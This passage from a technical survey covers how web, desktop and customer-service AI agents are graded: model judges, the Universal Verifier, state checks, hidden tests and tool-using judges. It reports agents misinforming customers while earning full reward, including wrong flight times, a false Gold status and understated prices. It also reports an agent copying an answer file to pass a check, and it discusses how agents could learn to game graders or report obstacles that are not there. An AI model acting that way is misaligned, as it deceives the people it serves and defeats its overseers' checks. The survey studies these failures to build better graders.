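In reinforcement learning, the effect of the judge's errors depends on how hard the task is. About 27% of the test runs in AgentRewardBench succeeded, so the precision and recall of the GPT-4o judge with accessibility trees imply that it passed about 13% of failed runs. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task that it cannot yet do. If the judge's errors are independent, the judge has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least one attempt. If it passes exactly one, the average score is 0.125, so GRPO reinforces the false success for scoring 0.875 above average and discourages the other attempts for scoring 0.125 below it. A perfect grader would have scored all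 eight at 0 and taught the agent nothing, so on tasks this hard the agent learns only from the judge's mistakes.

The judge's precision again depends on the agent's success rate. With the same error rates, it would be about 41% for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time and 90% for one that succeeds 60% of the time.

The official rules mostly err by failing good runs, which is probably less harmful than passing bad ones. An agent that fails for writing a full sentence instead of "Acadia National Park" can learn to reply with just the name. In the meantime, the rules waste many good runs, which slows training.

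### Newer judges on the same data

Xue and colleagues report that WebJudge passed the 70% precision ceiling on AgentRewardBench, reaching 73.7% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini. Recall was 71.2% with GPT-4o and 47.8% with o4-mini, so the o4-mini version nearly matched the precision of the official rules by rejecting even more successful runs than they do.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer models on 292 of the runs without screenshots. The judges read the goal, the actions, shortened reasoning and part of the last page's accessibility tree. Language models that wrote out a verdict had precision of 77% to 89% and recall of 35% to 65%. Kev-4B, a small model built for quick decisions, had lower precision (65.3%) and higher recall (88.0%). The success rate in this subset (32%) is higher than in the full test set, which makes high precision somewhat easier to reach. Still, the result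 suggests that better models account for a good part of the progress, since these judges saw less of the run than WebJudge does.

Much of the difference between these judges may only be in how strict they are, which a developer can adjust if the judge returns a score. Wan and colleagues' judge returns one, and its AUROC on AgentRewardBench is 0.935. When they set its threshold to match CUAJudge's false-positive rate, it identified 70% of the successful runs, compared with 54% for CUAJudge. When they matched the rate of another judge, World-State-Model, it identified 80%, compared with 72% for World-State-Model. Their judge therefore separated successes from failures better than the other two at those rates, and a developer using it for training can choose a threshold that accepts few false successes without discarding most of the good runs.

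AgentRewardBench's labels now limit what it can measure. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which presents a rival verifier, reports that an expert rechecked 30 runs the benchmark counts as successes and rejected 8. In one of the 8, the agent was supposed to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. The sample is small and only one person checked it, but if a similar share of the other success labels is wrong, correctly failing those runs lowers a strict judge's recall.

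## Judging computer-use agents from every screenshot

The expert who rejected 8 of 30 AgentRewardBench successes was checking them for the team behind the Universal Verifier, a judge that reads every screenshot of a web agent's run. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the browser-software company Browserbase, argue that judges fail on long runs if they see only the last few screenshots, or if they get all of them in one prompt and must find the few that matter. The Universal Verifier reads each screenshot in a separate call.

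### One call per screenshot

A model first turns the task into a rubric of separate criteria. The verifier then makes one call per screenshot to score the image's relevance to each criterion from 0 to 10. For each criterion, it keeps the highest-scoring screenshots, up to a fixed number, and a model examines each one for evidence. Later calls use this evidence to score the rubric.

In one example, the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and then buy it on Amazon. Early screenshots scored up to 10 on identifying the product and 0 on making the purchase, while the last screenshot scored 10 on the purchase. WebJudge gives each screenshot a single score for the whole task, so if it has to drop some, it can keep many screenshots relevant to one requirement and drop the only one relevant to another. Choosing screenshots separately for each criterion prevents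 this.

A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls: three to write the rubric and score it from the agent's actions, 47 to rate the screenshots (one per screenshot), ten to examine the selected ones and five to reach the verdicts. The 47 rating calls can run in parallel on a smaller model. A longer run adds rating calls but doesn't lengthen any prompt.

The verifier can still lose evidence. Like WebJudge, it rates each image on its own, so it can miss a change between pages. It also ignores a screenshot that scores below 5 on a criterion if a later one scores above 7. Microsoft publishes the verifier with the code for its Fara agents, so it is probably the judge that, according to *RMSWeb*, marked successful runs as failures mostly because it missed evidence.

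### Writing the rubric before seeing the run

Rosset and colleagues estimate that about half of their gains in agreement with people came from better rubrics. In early versions of the grader, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the model tended to write criteria that suited whatever the agent had done. The final version writes the rubric from the task alone.

Models also write rubrics with requirements the user didn't ask for. One user asked for a live music event in Nashville and songs by its performers. The old rubric also required ticket information, an event link and Spotify links, so the run earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those criteria, it earned 5 of 6 and passed.

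Each criterion must also be independent of the others, so that an agent loses points for a mistake only once. In one task, an agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth. Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. If a user asks for the price of a window seat on a flight that turns out not to exist, the verifier leaves the seat price out of the score.

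The verifier scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text actions and then with the screenshots. A judge that has the images may use them to support a claim the agent had no basis for, and comparing the two scores helps expose this. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. When the agent's account and the screenshots conflict, the verifier goes by the screenshots.

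### Scoring effort apart from results

The verifier returns a process score and a yes-or-no outcome. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available on the criteria that apply, and the outcome is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The two differ mainly when something outside the agent's control blocks it. For example, an agent that finds the right product, reaches a login wall and reports this clearly gets full process credit but fails on outcome. The verifier deducts process points for avoidable faults, such as choosing the wrong product, inventing information or giving up after one attempt.

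A separate pass checks for actions that nobody requested, since a rubric written in advance cannot list them. For example, a user asked an agent to compare two shops' delivery options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the cart. An agent loses some process points for side effects like this and nearly always fails on outcome.

In training, the process score could give an agent a reason to admit that a site had blocked it, since an outcome reward gives no credit for the admission. The agent could also learn to report obstacles too readily, so the verifier must judge whether the obstacle was real and whether the agent tried hard enough to get around it.

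### Agreement with people

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench from 246 runs by Fara-7B, a 7-billion-parameter web agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 of them, and annotators hired through Browserbase labelled 106. The table compares three judges with the human outcome labels. WebVoyager's evaluator receives the screenshots and the final answer, and WebJudge receives selected screenshots and the actions.

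| Judge and model | Microsoft runs: kappa | Failures passed | Successes failed | Browserbase runs: kappa | Failures passed | Successes failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager evaluator, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager evaluator, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
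| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The paper's summary compares a false-positive rate near zero with at least 45% for WebVoyager and 22% for WebJudge, two older judges. The older judges' rates are from the Microsoft runs, with the judges using their original models.

The Browserbase labels in the table favour the Universal Verifier because they include changes annotators made after seeing its verdicts and the reasons for them. The annotators had first judged each run without seeing the verdict. About one in six outcome judgements changed, and 31 of the 34 changes went from success to failure after the verifier had reported a fault.

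The verifier's kappa with the annotators' first judgements was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the annotators themselves, and it marked as failures 62% of the runs they had called successful. The headline claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other therefore depends, for outcomes, on labels that the verifier influenced. The finding that it rarely passes a failed run is better supported, because its false-positive rate was 5% on the first judgements.

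Many of the revisions were probably right. In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 within several limits. The annotator passed it because it had applied all the correct filters, but the verifier found a cheaper car in the filtered results. But people may also defer to a detailed explanation. Researchers could measure this by showing annotators some deliberately wrong verdicts and counting how many they accept.

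The Microsoft labels don't have this problem, but Rosset tuned the verifier on the same 140 runs. Only about 59 of those runs were failures, judging by the increments in the published rates. Even a judge that passed none of 59 failures could have a true false-positive rate of about 6%.

Small differences in the false-positive rate matter in training. In the AgentRewardBench example of eight attempts at a task that the agent cannot yet do, the judge had about a two-in-three chance of wrongly passing at least one. That chance would be about 8% at a false-positive rate of 1%, 49% at a rate of 8%, and over 99% at the 45% rate of WebVoyager's evaluator with GPT-4o.

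The error rates may also differ for other agents. On WebVoyager, Fara-7B's success rate was 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier, about half the 74.6% from the benchmark's own evaluator. Correcting for the errors in the table puts the true rate at around 50% to 55%. For an agent based on GPT-5, the rates were 71.0% from the verifier and 90.6% from the benchmark's evaluator. The same correction gives this agent an impossible success rate of over 100%, so the verifier must reject a smaller share of GPT-5's good runs than of Fara-7B's.

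### Whether a stronger model rescues the older judges

Rosset and colleagues gave the older judges, WebVoyager's evaluator and WebJudge, the same model that their own Universal Verifier uses, GPT-5.2. Both became much stricter. The share of failed Microsoft runs that WebVoyager's evaluator passed fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successful runs it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. WebJudge's kappa on the Microsoft runs fell from 0.44 to 0.33. They conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, not its model.

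The Universal Verifier's design accounts for much of its advantage in overall agreement. With weaker models, it still reached a kappa of 0.53 (GPT-4o) and 0.59 (o4-mini) on the Microsoft runs, well above the older judges with the same models. The choice of model matters more for false positives. The verifier passed 36% of failed runs with GPT-4o and 15% with o4-mini, so a developer who copied the design but used a weaker model would not get a false positive rate near zero.

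### Asking an AI agent to design the verifier

Rosset wrote the verifier's prompts over three weeks and 32 experiments, reaching a kappa of about 0.7. The researchers then tested whether Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, could do the same. They replaced the roughly 2,000 lines of prompts with placeholders but kept the 3,000 lines of code. They also told the agent the design principles. The agent kept a change only if it raised kappa without raising the false-positive rate, and a separate agent checked that it was not copying test cases into the prompts.

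After about a day, its kappa levelled off near 0.55. The paper calls this 70% of expert quality, though 0.55 is closer to 80% of 0.7. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and reworded rules to fix individual errors. Rosset saw the verifier failing runs over trivial points and wrote a general rule to separate these from critical failures. Changes of this kind produced the largest gains. The agent had the code and the principles from the start, so the experiment probably understates how much it would have struggled alone.

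In another experiment, the agent started from Rosset's best prompts and improved on them. Its most effective change passed the rubric score to the call that decides the outcome. If a run had earned at least 95% of its points, the judge had to name a specific critical problem before failing it. But kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 for identical prompts, and a repeat of the agent's best configuration scored 0.64, so part of the improvement was luck.

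### Every step in a single request

*OSWorld-Pro*, from researchers at NVIDIA, instead puts every screenshot in one request. Its agents work on a Linux desktop. Their tasks average nine subgoals, each of which depends on the earlier ones. In one task, the agent has to produce a spreadsheet with a chart, a written report and a slide presentation that reuses the chart.

For each step in 305 runs, people recorded the intended subgoal, whether that subgoal was possible in the environment, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. This took more than 5,000 hours.

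The researchers first asked a model about each pairing of a step with a subgoal in a separate call. An average run has 55 steps, so this took about 500 calls per run before any follow-up questions. They then made one call per step and told the model which subgoals earlier steps had targeted. This took far fewer calls, but each had to wait for the one before. Their final judge receives all the steps at once, each with its screenshot, reasoning and action, and labels the whole run.

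Such a request can contain hundreds of screenshots and reach 500 MB. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted it. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about the payload size, the number of images or the context window. An average run uses about 145,000 input tokens, which many current models could read, so at least some of these limits come from how providers accept images, not from how much their models can process. The longest run has 149 steps and would need about 390,000 tokens at the same rate. Compressing the images would shrink the payload but might blur small text.

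The table shows how closely the three GPT-5.6 models, at their highest reasoning setting, agree with the human labels. The first row shows the agreement of a second person who labelled the runs independently. The four step-level columns use F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over "yes" and "no" answers. Each counts only the steps on which the judge got the previous column right. The run column is 100 minus the average error in the percentage of subgoals completed.

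| Judge | Subgoal targeted | Possible | Progress | Completed | Subgoals judged correctly | Run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.6% | 96.0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 94.1% | 93.0 | $0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 93.9% | 92.4 | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 91.2% | 89.6 | $0.05 |

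The judges come close to people at deciding whether the agent completed a subgoal. The agents completed about 65% of subgoals, so a judge that marked every one complete would be right about 65% of the time. Luna costs a sixteenth as much as Sol and scores about three points lower on both subgoals and runs.

The judge's errors on individual subgoals matter more when a developer wants to know whether the agent completed everything, which is the benchmark's main measure of success. If errors were independent, a judge that labels 94.1% of subgoals correctly would get all nine right in about 57% of runs. Real errors probably cluster because the subgoals depend on one another, so the true figure is likely higher. The share of subgoals completed would still be a more reliable reward than an all-or-nothing score.

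All three models do much worse at recognising when a subgoal is impossible. People marked the targeted subgoal as impossible in 15.3% of cases, while Sol did so in 9.7% with no reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning. It is often hard to tell a missing menu option from one that the agent hasn't found, and the human annotators also agreed less on this question. The Universal Verifier's process score depends on a similar judgement about whether an obstacle was beyond the agent's control. On the Microsoft runs, the verifier's agreement with people was lower on process (kappa 0.59) than on outcome (0.64).

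The NVIDIA researchers also considered whether Sol might favour its own runs. Sol ranked four Claude models above itself on tasks completed in full, which they found reassuring. But it credited the three GPT-5.6 agents with about 93% of the feasible subgoals, a higher share than any other agent received.

### Replacing the images with text

A developer can also avoid the payload limit by describing the run in words. According to *Surfer 2*, the desktop agent Agent S3 makes several attempts at a task, and a model converts each one into a "behavior narrative", a short account of the agent's actions and their effects. A judge compares the narratives and picks the best attempt. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), this method raised the success rate on OSWorld by 7.3 points to 69.9% with GPT-5, and by 10.4 points to 60.2% with the smaller GPT-5 Mini.

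These gains show that the narratives keep enough detail to choose between attempts. A training reward also has to reflect when every attempt has failed, which a comparison alone can't do because it always picks a winner.

### Errors with the evidence in view

Judges still make errors when they see every screenshot. The Youtu-Agent team's *CUARewardBench* (2025) tests judges on 272 labelled OSWorld runs and 346 individual steps. Each run has fewer than 25 steps, so length is less of an obstacle. The best of the seven open vision models tested was GLM-4.5V, which has 106 billion parameters. With a strict prompt, 82.9% of the runs it accepted had succeeded and 77.6% of the runs it rejected had failed. With a lenient prompt, those figures were 76.8% and 90.4%. It was less accurate on individual steps, reaching about 68% at best.

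The team examined 53 of GLM-4.5V's errors. In 19, the model reasoned badly from evidence it had read correctly, in 16 it misread an image, and in nine it misunderstood what the agent had done. For example, it passed an agent that had struck through a line of text but missed the last few characters. In eight more, it lacked knowledge of the software. Only one error occurred because the screenshots could not contain the necessary evidence. The agent had to compress an image to under 600 KB, and nothing on the screen showed the file size.

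Training models on computer-use tasks did not reliably make them better judges. GUI-OWL-32B, trained to operate computers, judged runs worse than the general model it was based on and wrote shorter reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on data from 43 Chrome tasks recognised only 20% of successful runs.

As a remedy, the team combines three judges, made from two models and two prompts, and accepts a verdict only when all three agree. Precision rises to 89.8%, and 93.3% of the rejected runs really failed. But the judges disagree on about 35% of runs and 55% of steps, which then receive no score. Discarding them means more runs are needed, and they may be the cases an agent would learn most from. The team did not test the method in training.

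### Verifiers as rewards

Browserbase, which sells tools that use the Universal Verifier, calls it the first verifier accurate enough to trust as a reward model, but the paper reports no agent trained on its scores. Other projects have trained agents on a verifier's judgements. *STEVE* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter desktop agent on yes-or-no labels for individual steps, which let it learn from good and bad actions in the same run. It outperformed agents trained only by imitation. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) used a verifier's verdicts on whether the task was complete as the reward for GRPO training of a 35-billion-parameter agent.

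An agent can learn to exploit a verifier that stays fixed during training. *Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* describes training the two in alternation. The verifier learns from pairs of actions for the same point in a task, one from a trusted demonstration and one proposed by the agent. It then scores the agent's steps to provide the reward. Because each round uses the agent's latest proposals, the verifier can learn to reject new kinds of plausible mistakes.

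The reward for a run is the minimum of its step scores, or a smoothed minimum. If ten steps score 0.9 and one scores 0.2, the average is 0.84 but the minimum is 0.2. An agent can't make up for one bad step with many good ones, but it also gets little credit for correcting a mistake. The method also risks penalising a valid route that differs from the demonstration.

The researchers report state-of-the-art precision on AgentRewardBench for their verifier. The 7-billion-parameter agent is competitive on Mind2Web and on ScreenSpot, which tests whether a model can locate items on a screen. These results do not establish whether an agent trained this way completes more real tasks or makes fewer false claims of success.

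## Grading from evidence the agent did not write

In CUARewardBench, judges could not tell from any screenshot whether an image was under 600 KB, but a short program could have read the file size from the disk. Developers get this kind of independent evidence from state checks, hidden tests that run after the agent stops, and judges that can open files and run commands.

### Comparing the final state with a specification

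A state check needs a description of how the environment should look after a successful run. For each τ-bench task, Yao and colleagues wrote down the database changes that a correct agent would make. The grader in tau2-bench replays the listed actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. For the refund, the list would contain only a €108 refund on that order, and the agent could look up anything along the way.

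*SpeechGym* (2026), an environment for training voice agents, uses the tau2-bench grader unchanged as its reward. Besides the database comparison, the grader can check whether the replies contain required strings such as a confirmation number, whether the agent called the required tools with the right arguments, whether the user's own device ended in the right state, and whether statements written for the task are true, for example that the agent confirmed the refund. Each task uses some of these five checks, and the reward is the product of their scores, so failing one check makes the reward zero.

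Desktop software rarely has a single database to compare. In *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), each task has a function that queries the virtual machine after the agent finishes, for example to check whether a setting has changed. Benchmark developers must also decide what counts as finished. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of web interfaces, counts only committed changes, so an agent that selects the right option but doesn't press a required "Apply" button fails. Each task also lists near misses that must not pass.

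### Checkers written by a model

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automated the writing of state checks for 33 desktop applications and 1,000 tasks. For each application, a coding agent looked for a reliable way to read its state, such as a browser's debugging interface, a settings database or the saved file. It then wrote about 18 small commands per application, each returning particular facts. A task combines about seven checks, and the reward is the share that pass. The software tries to save the agent's work before checking it, so an agent that forgets to save may still pass, unlike in *ComponentBench*.

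The checkers contained many errors even after passing their own tests. Wei and colleagues ran a strong agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the checkers' verdicts with those of a model that had inspected each run. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checker was at fault in 76 of them, about one in six of the 450. An automatic repair procedure, which could change the checker but not the task or the recorded run, fixed 68 of the 76. The checkers' agreement with human labels on 120 runs rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The procedure can't find errors that the checker and the model share.

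Wei and colleagues also graded the 120 runs with a model judge, which used the same checklist, picked out the relevant steps and examined their screenshots. It matched the human verdict on 95 runs, while the repaired checkers matched it on 113. Many important mistakes are tiny on the screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring ones. The comparison somewhat favours programs, because the benchmark includes only tasks that a program can check.

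A state check also works regardless of how the agent reached the final state. On 343 of the tasks, the same checkers graded Claude Sonnet 4.6 using the graphical interface and using the command line without screenshots. It succeeded 73.0% of the time through the graphical interface and 67.2% of the time from the command line, where it took less than a quarter as long.

### Tests the agent has not seen

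For software, the usual independent evidence is a hidden test, which runs the agent's code and checks that it behaves correctly. *SWE-rebench* (2025) collects such tests from pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a project, often with tests included. It runs the tests on the code before and after the developer's change, and keeps the task only if at least one test fails before the change, all the failing tests pass after it, and no test that passed before the change fails after it. Without the first condition, an agent could pass by changing nothing.

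A hidden test is unfair if it requires something that isn't in the instructions. For *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a model reviews each task to confirm that the instructions contain enough information for an agent to pass without giving away the hidden answers. A reference solution must also pass every hidden case. In *Veritas* (2026), a model writes the checker from the task's instructions and starting environment, and the checker may not require any file format, location or method that the instructions don't prescribe. These rules address the problem that led the official graders in AgentRewardBench to reject 44% of good runs.

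A checker that gives a reference solution full marks may still accept wrong work. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, tested this at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and environments. They had coding models generate 603 checkers for office work such as spreadsheets and financial memos, and every checker gave its reference answer full marks. For 38 tasks, they then changed the most important number in the finished document, and none of the 38 checkers failed it. In 25 cases the score stayed at 1.0. In the other 13, one item failed, but the total fell by only 0.4% to 10.7% because it was a weighted average of many items.

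OpenComputer's reward is also an average. With seven checks, an agent that refunds €120 and gets everything else right would score 0.86. In GRPO, training would reinforce that run whenever the group's average was lower. Tau2-bench multiplies its scores, which avoids this problem but gives an agent that completed most of a long task the same zero as one that did nothing. Shi and colleagues describe a task from the benchmark OSWorld 2.0 in which the agent has to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist across ten files. The grader makes one yes-or-no comparison with a reference file, and a leading model scored 0 while two weaker ones scored 1.

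Their solution is to make the most important facts pass-or-fail conditions and give partial credit for the rest. For the refund, a wrong amount would fail the run whatever else the agent did. They also recommend testing every new checker on deliberately damaged work, as they did with the 38 documents.

The same analysis found a different weakness in model judges, which can give identical outputs different scores. Scale's judge scored three copies of one output 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a program gave all three the same score. Shi and colleagues therefore use programs for items such as counts and formats, and a judge for items that need interpretation. When both graded the same outputs, the programs agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items the judge passed. That figure excludes items the judge failed, so it doesn't show how often the programs pass bad work.

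### Judges that can investigate

A judge with tools can look for evidence even when no one has written a check for the task. *AJ-Bench* measures how much this helps, using 516 labelled runs of 155 tasks. The tasks cover web research, work on files and databases, and editing office documents through a graphical interface. For all but the web research tasks, the researchers replay the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state, so the judge can query the database, read the files or operate the application.

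Tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1, the benchmark's main measure, from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, scored 75.1, so tools brought the two weaker models roughly level with it.

F1 hides the error that does the most damage in training, which is passing a failed run. The table gives the share of failed runs that each judge passed or, in the two search rows, the share of incorrect items.

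| Type of task | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 40% | 18% | 44% | 41% |
| Deep web search | 39% | 37% | 21% | 36% |
| Files | 42% | 38% | 50% | 49% |
| Databases | 46% | 35% | 70% | 57% |
| Presentations | 14% | 16% | 11% | 11% |
| Text documents | 39% | 28% | 39% | 28% |
| Spreadsheets | 37% | 9% | 33% | 19% |

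Tools reduced false passes substantially for spreadsheets, but hardly at all for files. DeepSeek improved largely by accepting more good runs, and on deep search it also accepted more bad items. A judge that passed every run on the file and database tasks would have an F1 of 62 to 64, because slightly under half of the runs succeeded. Both judges scored 60 to 66 on these tasks without tools and 67 to 73 with them. Either judge would still pass at least a third of failed runs if used as a training reward.

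Most of DeepSeek's errors came after it had found the evidence. On the file tasks, it misread a tool's output in about 56% of its errors and reasoned wrongly from correct evidence in about 37%. It failed to call the necessary tools in only about 5%. In one run, the agent was supposed to fix a bug in a program but changed an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file but focused on the agent's change and never examined the line with the bug. Similarly, Greenblatt's reviewers accepted the agent's account of its work.

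Some of the judge's errors may be disagreements about what the task requires. One agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder. It left one copy of each in place. The judge considered both readings of the task and called the agent's defensible, but the benchmark's script requires the agent to move every copy.

The judges were models from 2025, and stronger ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. More reasoning by the same model did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. Judging with tools was expensive enough that the researchers tested only these two models on the whole benchmark.

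Clear instructions may help a judge use its access well. The prompt in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tells the judge to run the product as its user would and warns that a page can load without working. If the judge can't run the decisive check, it must report the requirement as "unverified". It must also keep its test scripts out of the agent's workspace, since a judge with tools can alter what it is inspecting.

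*Reward Engine* (2026) separates three outcomes: the checker observed a violation, it had too little evidence, or it crashed. A developer who scores all three as failures would penalise agents for faults in the grader.

### Correct records and false statements

A state check doesn't cover the agent's reply, and the string check in τ-bench only tests whether the reply contains required text, so an agent loses no reward for promising a courier that nobody has booked. Training on this reward therefore doesn't discourage false promises.

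Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found runs of this kind when they audited three agents on τ-bench. In one, Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that his connecting flight left at 5 p.m., although the tool had returned 11 p.m. It booked the right flights, so it received the full reward. In another, GPT-5 looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member, saw that she had regular status, and then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that called her a Gold member. The expected outcome was an unchanged database, so this run also received full marks.

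False statements can also help an agent reach the right state. A customer agreed to pay $69 for a better cabin, but Mistral-Large-3 charged him $209 and told him so only afterwards. The database still matched the specification, because the task called for the upgrade. The agent can reach the expected state only if the customer accepts, and a simulated customer is probably more likely to accept a lower price. Training on the state check could therefore favour agents that understate prices. Cao and colleagues did not test this, because they trained no agents.

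Tasks the agent should refuse are a particular problem for database checks, because an agent that does nothing leaves the database exactly as the specification requires. One simulated customer wanted business class for three people for less than $1,000 extra, which wasn't possible. Mistral-Large-3 presented the price of one person's ticket as the total for all three. The customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the change and received full marks despite making an offer it should not have made.

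A second party that can see the result may catch some of these statements, as Advani suggested for the telecom tasks. But a customer who hears the wrong departure time usually has nothing to compare it with.

### How many successes break the rules

To estimate how common such runs are, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the transcript, the company's policy and the task's correct answer. It judged whether the agent had followed the policy, described the policy correctly, done what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. A successful run that failed any of the six tests counted as "corrupt".

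| Agent | Domain | Runs with full reward | Runs that also passed all six tests | Successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

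In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the benchmark's own score but fell behind it once the six tests were applied. A developer who chose between them on the state check alone would have picked the agent that misinformed customers more often.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs the judge flagged and confirmed 124 of them. They did not do the same for the successes the judge cleared, so they can't say how many violations it missed. A few confirmed cases happened because the simulated customer ended the conversation too early, as in the business-class example.

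The percentages also give every violation the same weight. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a run with a perfect reward in which the agent cancelled the right two flights. The agent broke a rule against subjective comments by telling the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", and it did not look up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. The paper's tool scored the run 85 out of 100, but an all-or-nothing rule would count it as a violation, just like the run that overcharged a customer. The range of 27% to 78% is therefore good evidence that full reward often accompanies some breach of procedure, but a poor estimate of how many customers were harmed.

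State checks also fail good work when their specification is too narrow. In one airline task, GPT-5 refused a customer's requests to cancel or change a ticket, which the policy did not allow. It then offered her a new booking, which the policy permits. She accepted, but the conversation ended before GPT-5 could make the booking. If it had, the change to the database would have reduced the reward to zero.

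### When the evidence is independent

Evidence is independent of the agent only to the extent that the agent could not have changed it. In τ-bench, the agent can access the database only through its tools, so the order record shows what the tools did. An agent that works at a command line can often change much more. A *Veritas* checker runs in the environment the agent left behind and relies on the software installed there. If the agent had altered a file or program the checker depends on, deliberately or by accident, the verdict would partly reflect the agent's changes. Developers can limit this risk by copying only the finished product into a clean environment and adding the tests there.

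The agent must also be unable to read the expected answer. *TRACE* (2026), in which agents investigate why an advertising campaign's results changed, keeps the correct causes in separate tables that the agent cannot access. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that had to write two financial risk reports, found the file with the expected answers and copied them. Its reports passed because the check compared them with the same answers.

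Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, measured how far scores depend on answers that agents find. They gave agents matched versions of the same tasks, with either the correct answer or a wrong one planted in the same place in a source. In one set of tests, agents scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher when the planted answer was correct. To tell whether an agent worked out its answer or found it, a grader needs the record of the run, not just the final answer.

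People who build training environments told Epoch AI, a research institute, that one of their main criteria for quality was how well an environment prevents agents from gaming the grader. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the risk of gaming is especially high when agents can write and run code, because they then have many unintended ways to complete a task.

### Costs, and tasks without a checker

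Most of the cost of a state check comes before the first run. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, estimates that a simulated website for training agents often costs about $20,000, and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At the $0.80 per full-transcript grade calculated earlier for a 200-step run, $20,000 would pay for 25,000 grades. But the price covers both the website and its checks, and developers can reuse the website for later models. Spread over 100,000 runs, the $20,000 comes to $0.20 per run.

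Generated checkers take less work to write but still need testing. Wei and colleagues needed 450 runs by a strong agent to find 76 faulty checkers, and Shi and colleagues found their weak checkers only by deliberately damaging documents. The environment builders Epoch AI interviewed also found it hard to add tasks without losing quality.

For some tasks, no reliable checker is possible. Wei and colleagues set aside 17 generated tasks for this reason. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects them as the user wanted. Seventeen is small next to 1,000, but it understates the problem because the researchers chose applications and tasks with checking in mind. On live websites, the developer can't query the company's database. For a research report or strategy memo, a program can check the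 figures and format but not whether the argument is sound.

A developer can leave such requirements to a judge or drop the tasks. *Reward Engine* records a requirement as unknown if no test can be attached to it, so that readers don't take the reward as evidence that it was checked. Wei and colleagues left their 17 tasks out of the benchmark. That keeps the scores reproducible, but an agent trained only on the remaining tasks would get no feedback on the work that is hardest to check.

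## What happens when the steps themselves are rewarded

If no program can check a task's result, or if the result shows little about how the agent reached it, a developer can reward the agent's steps. This differs from reading the steps to judge the result. In the refund example, a judge might read the payment tool's error message, conclude that no refund went through, and score the run 0. That is an outcome reward, even though the judge read the whole transcript. A process reward would reward the steps themselves, say 0.1 for verifying the customer and 0.1 for reading the policy, whether or not she got her refund.

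A judge can learn to check steps more closely even when it is rewarded only for a correct final verdict. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained judges this way, and their accuracy at finding the first error on AgentProcessBench rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The gains were larger and more consistent in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that judging a mathematical answer usually means checking each line of the derivation, while an agent may fail because of something it didn't do.

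### One score for a long run

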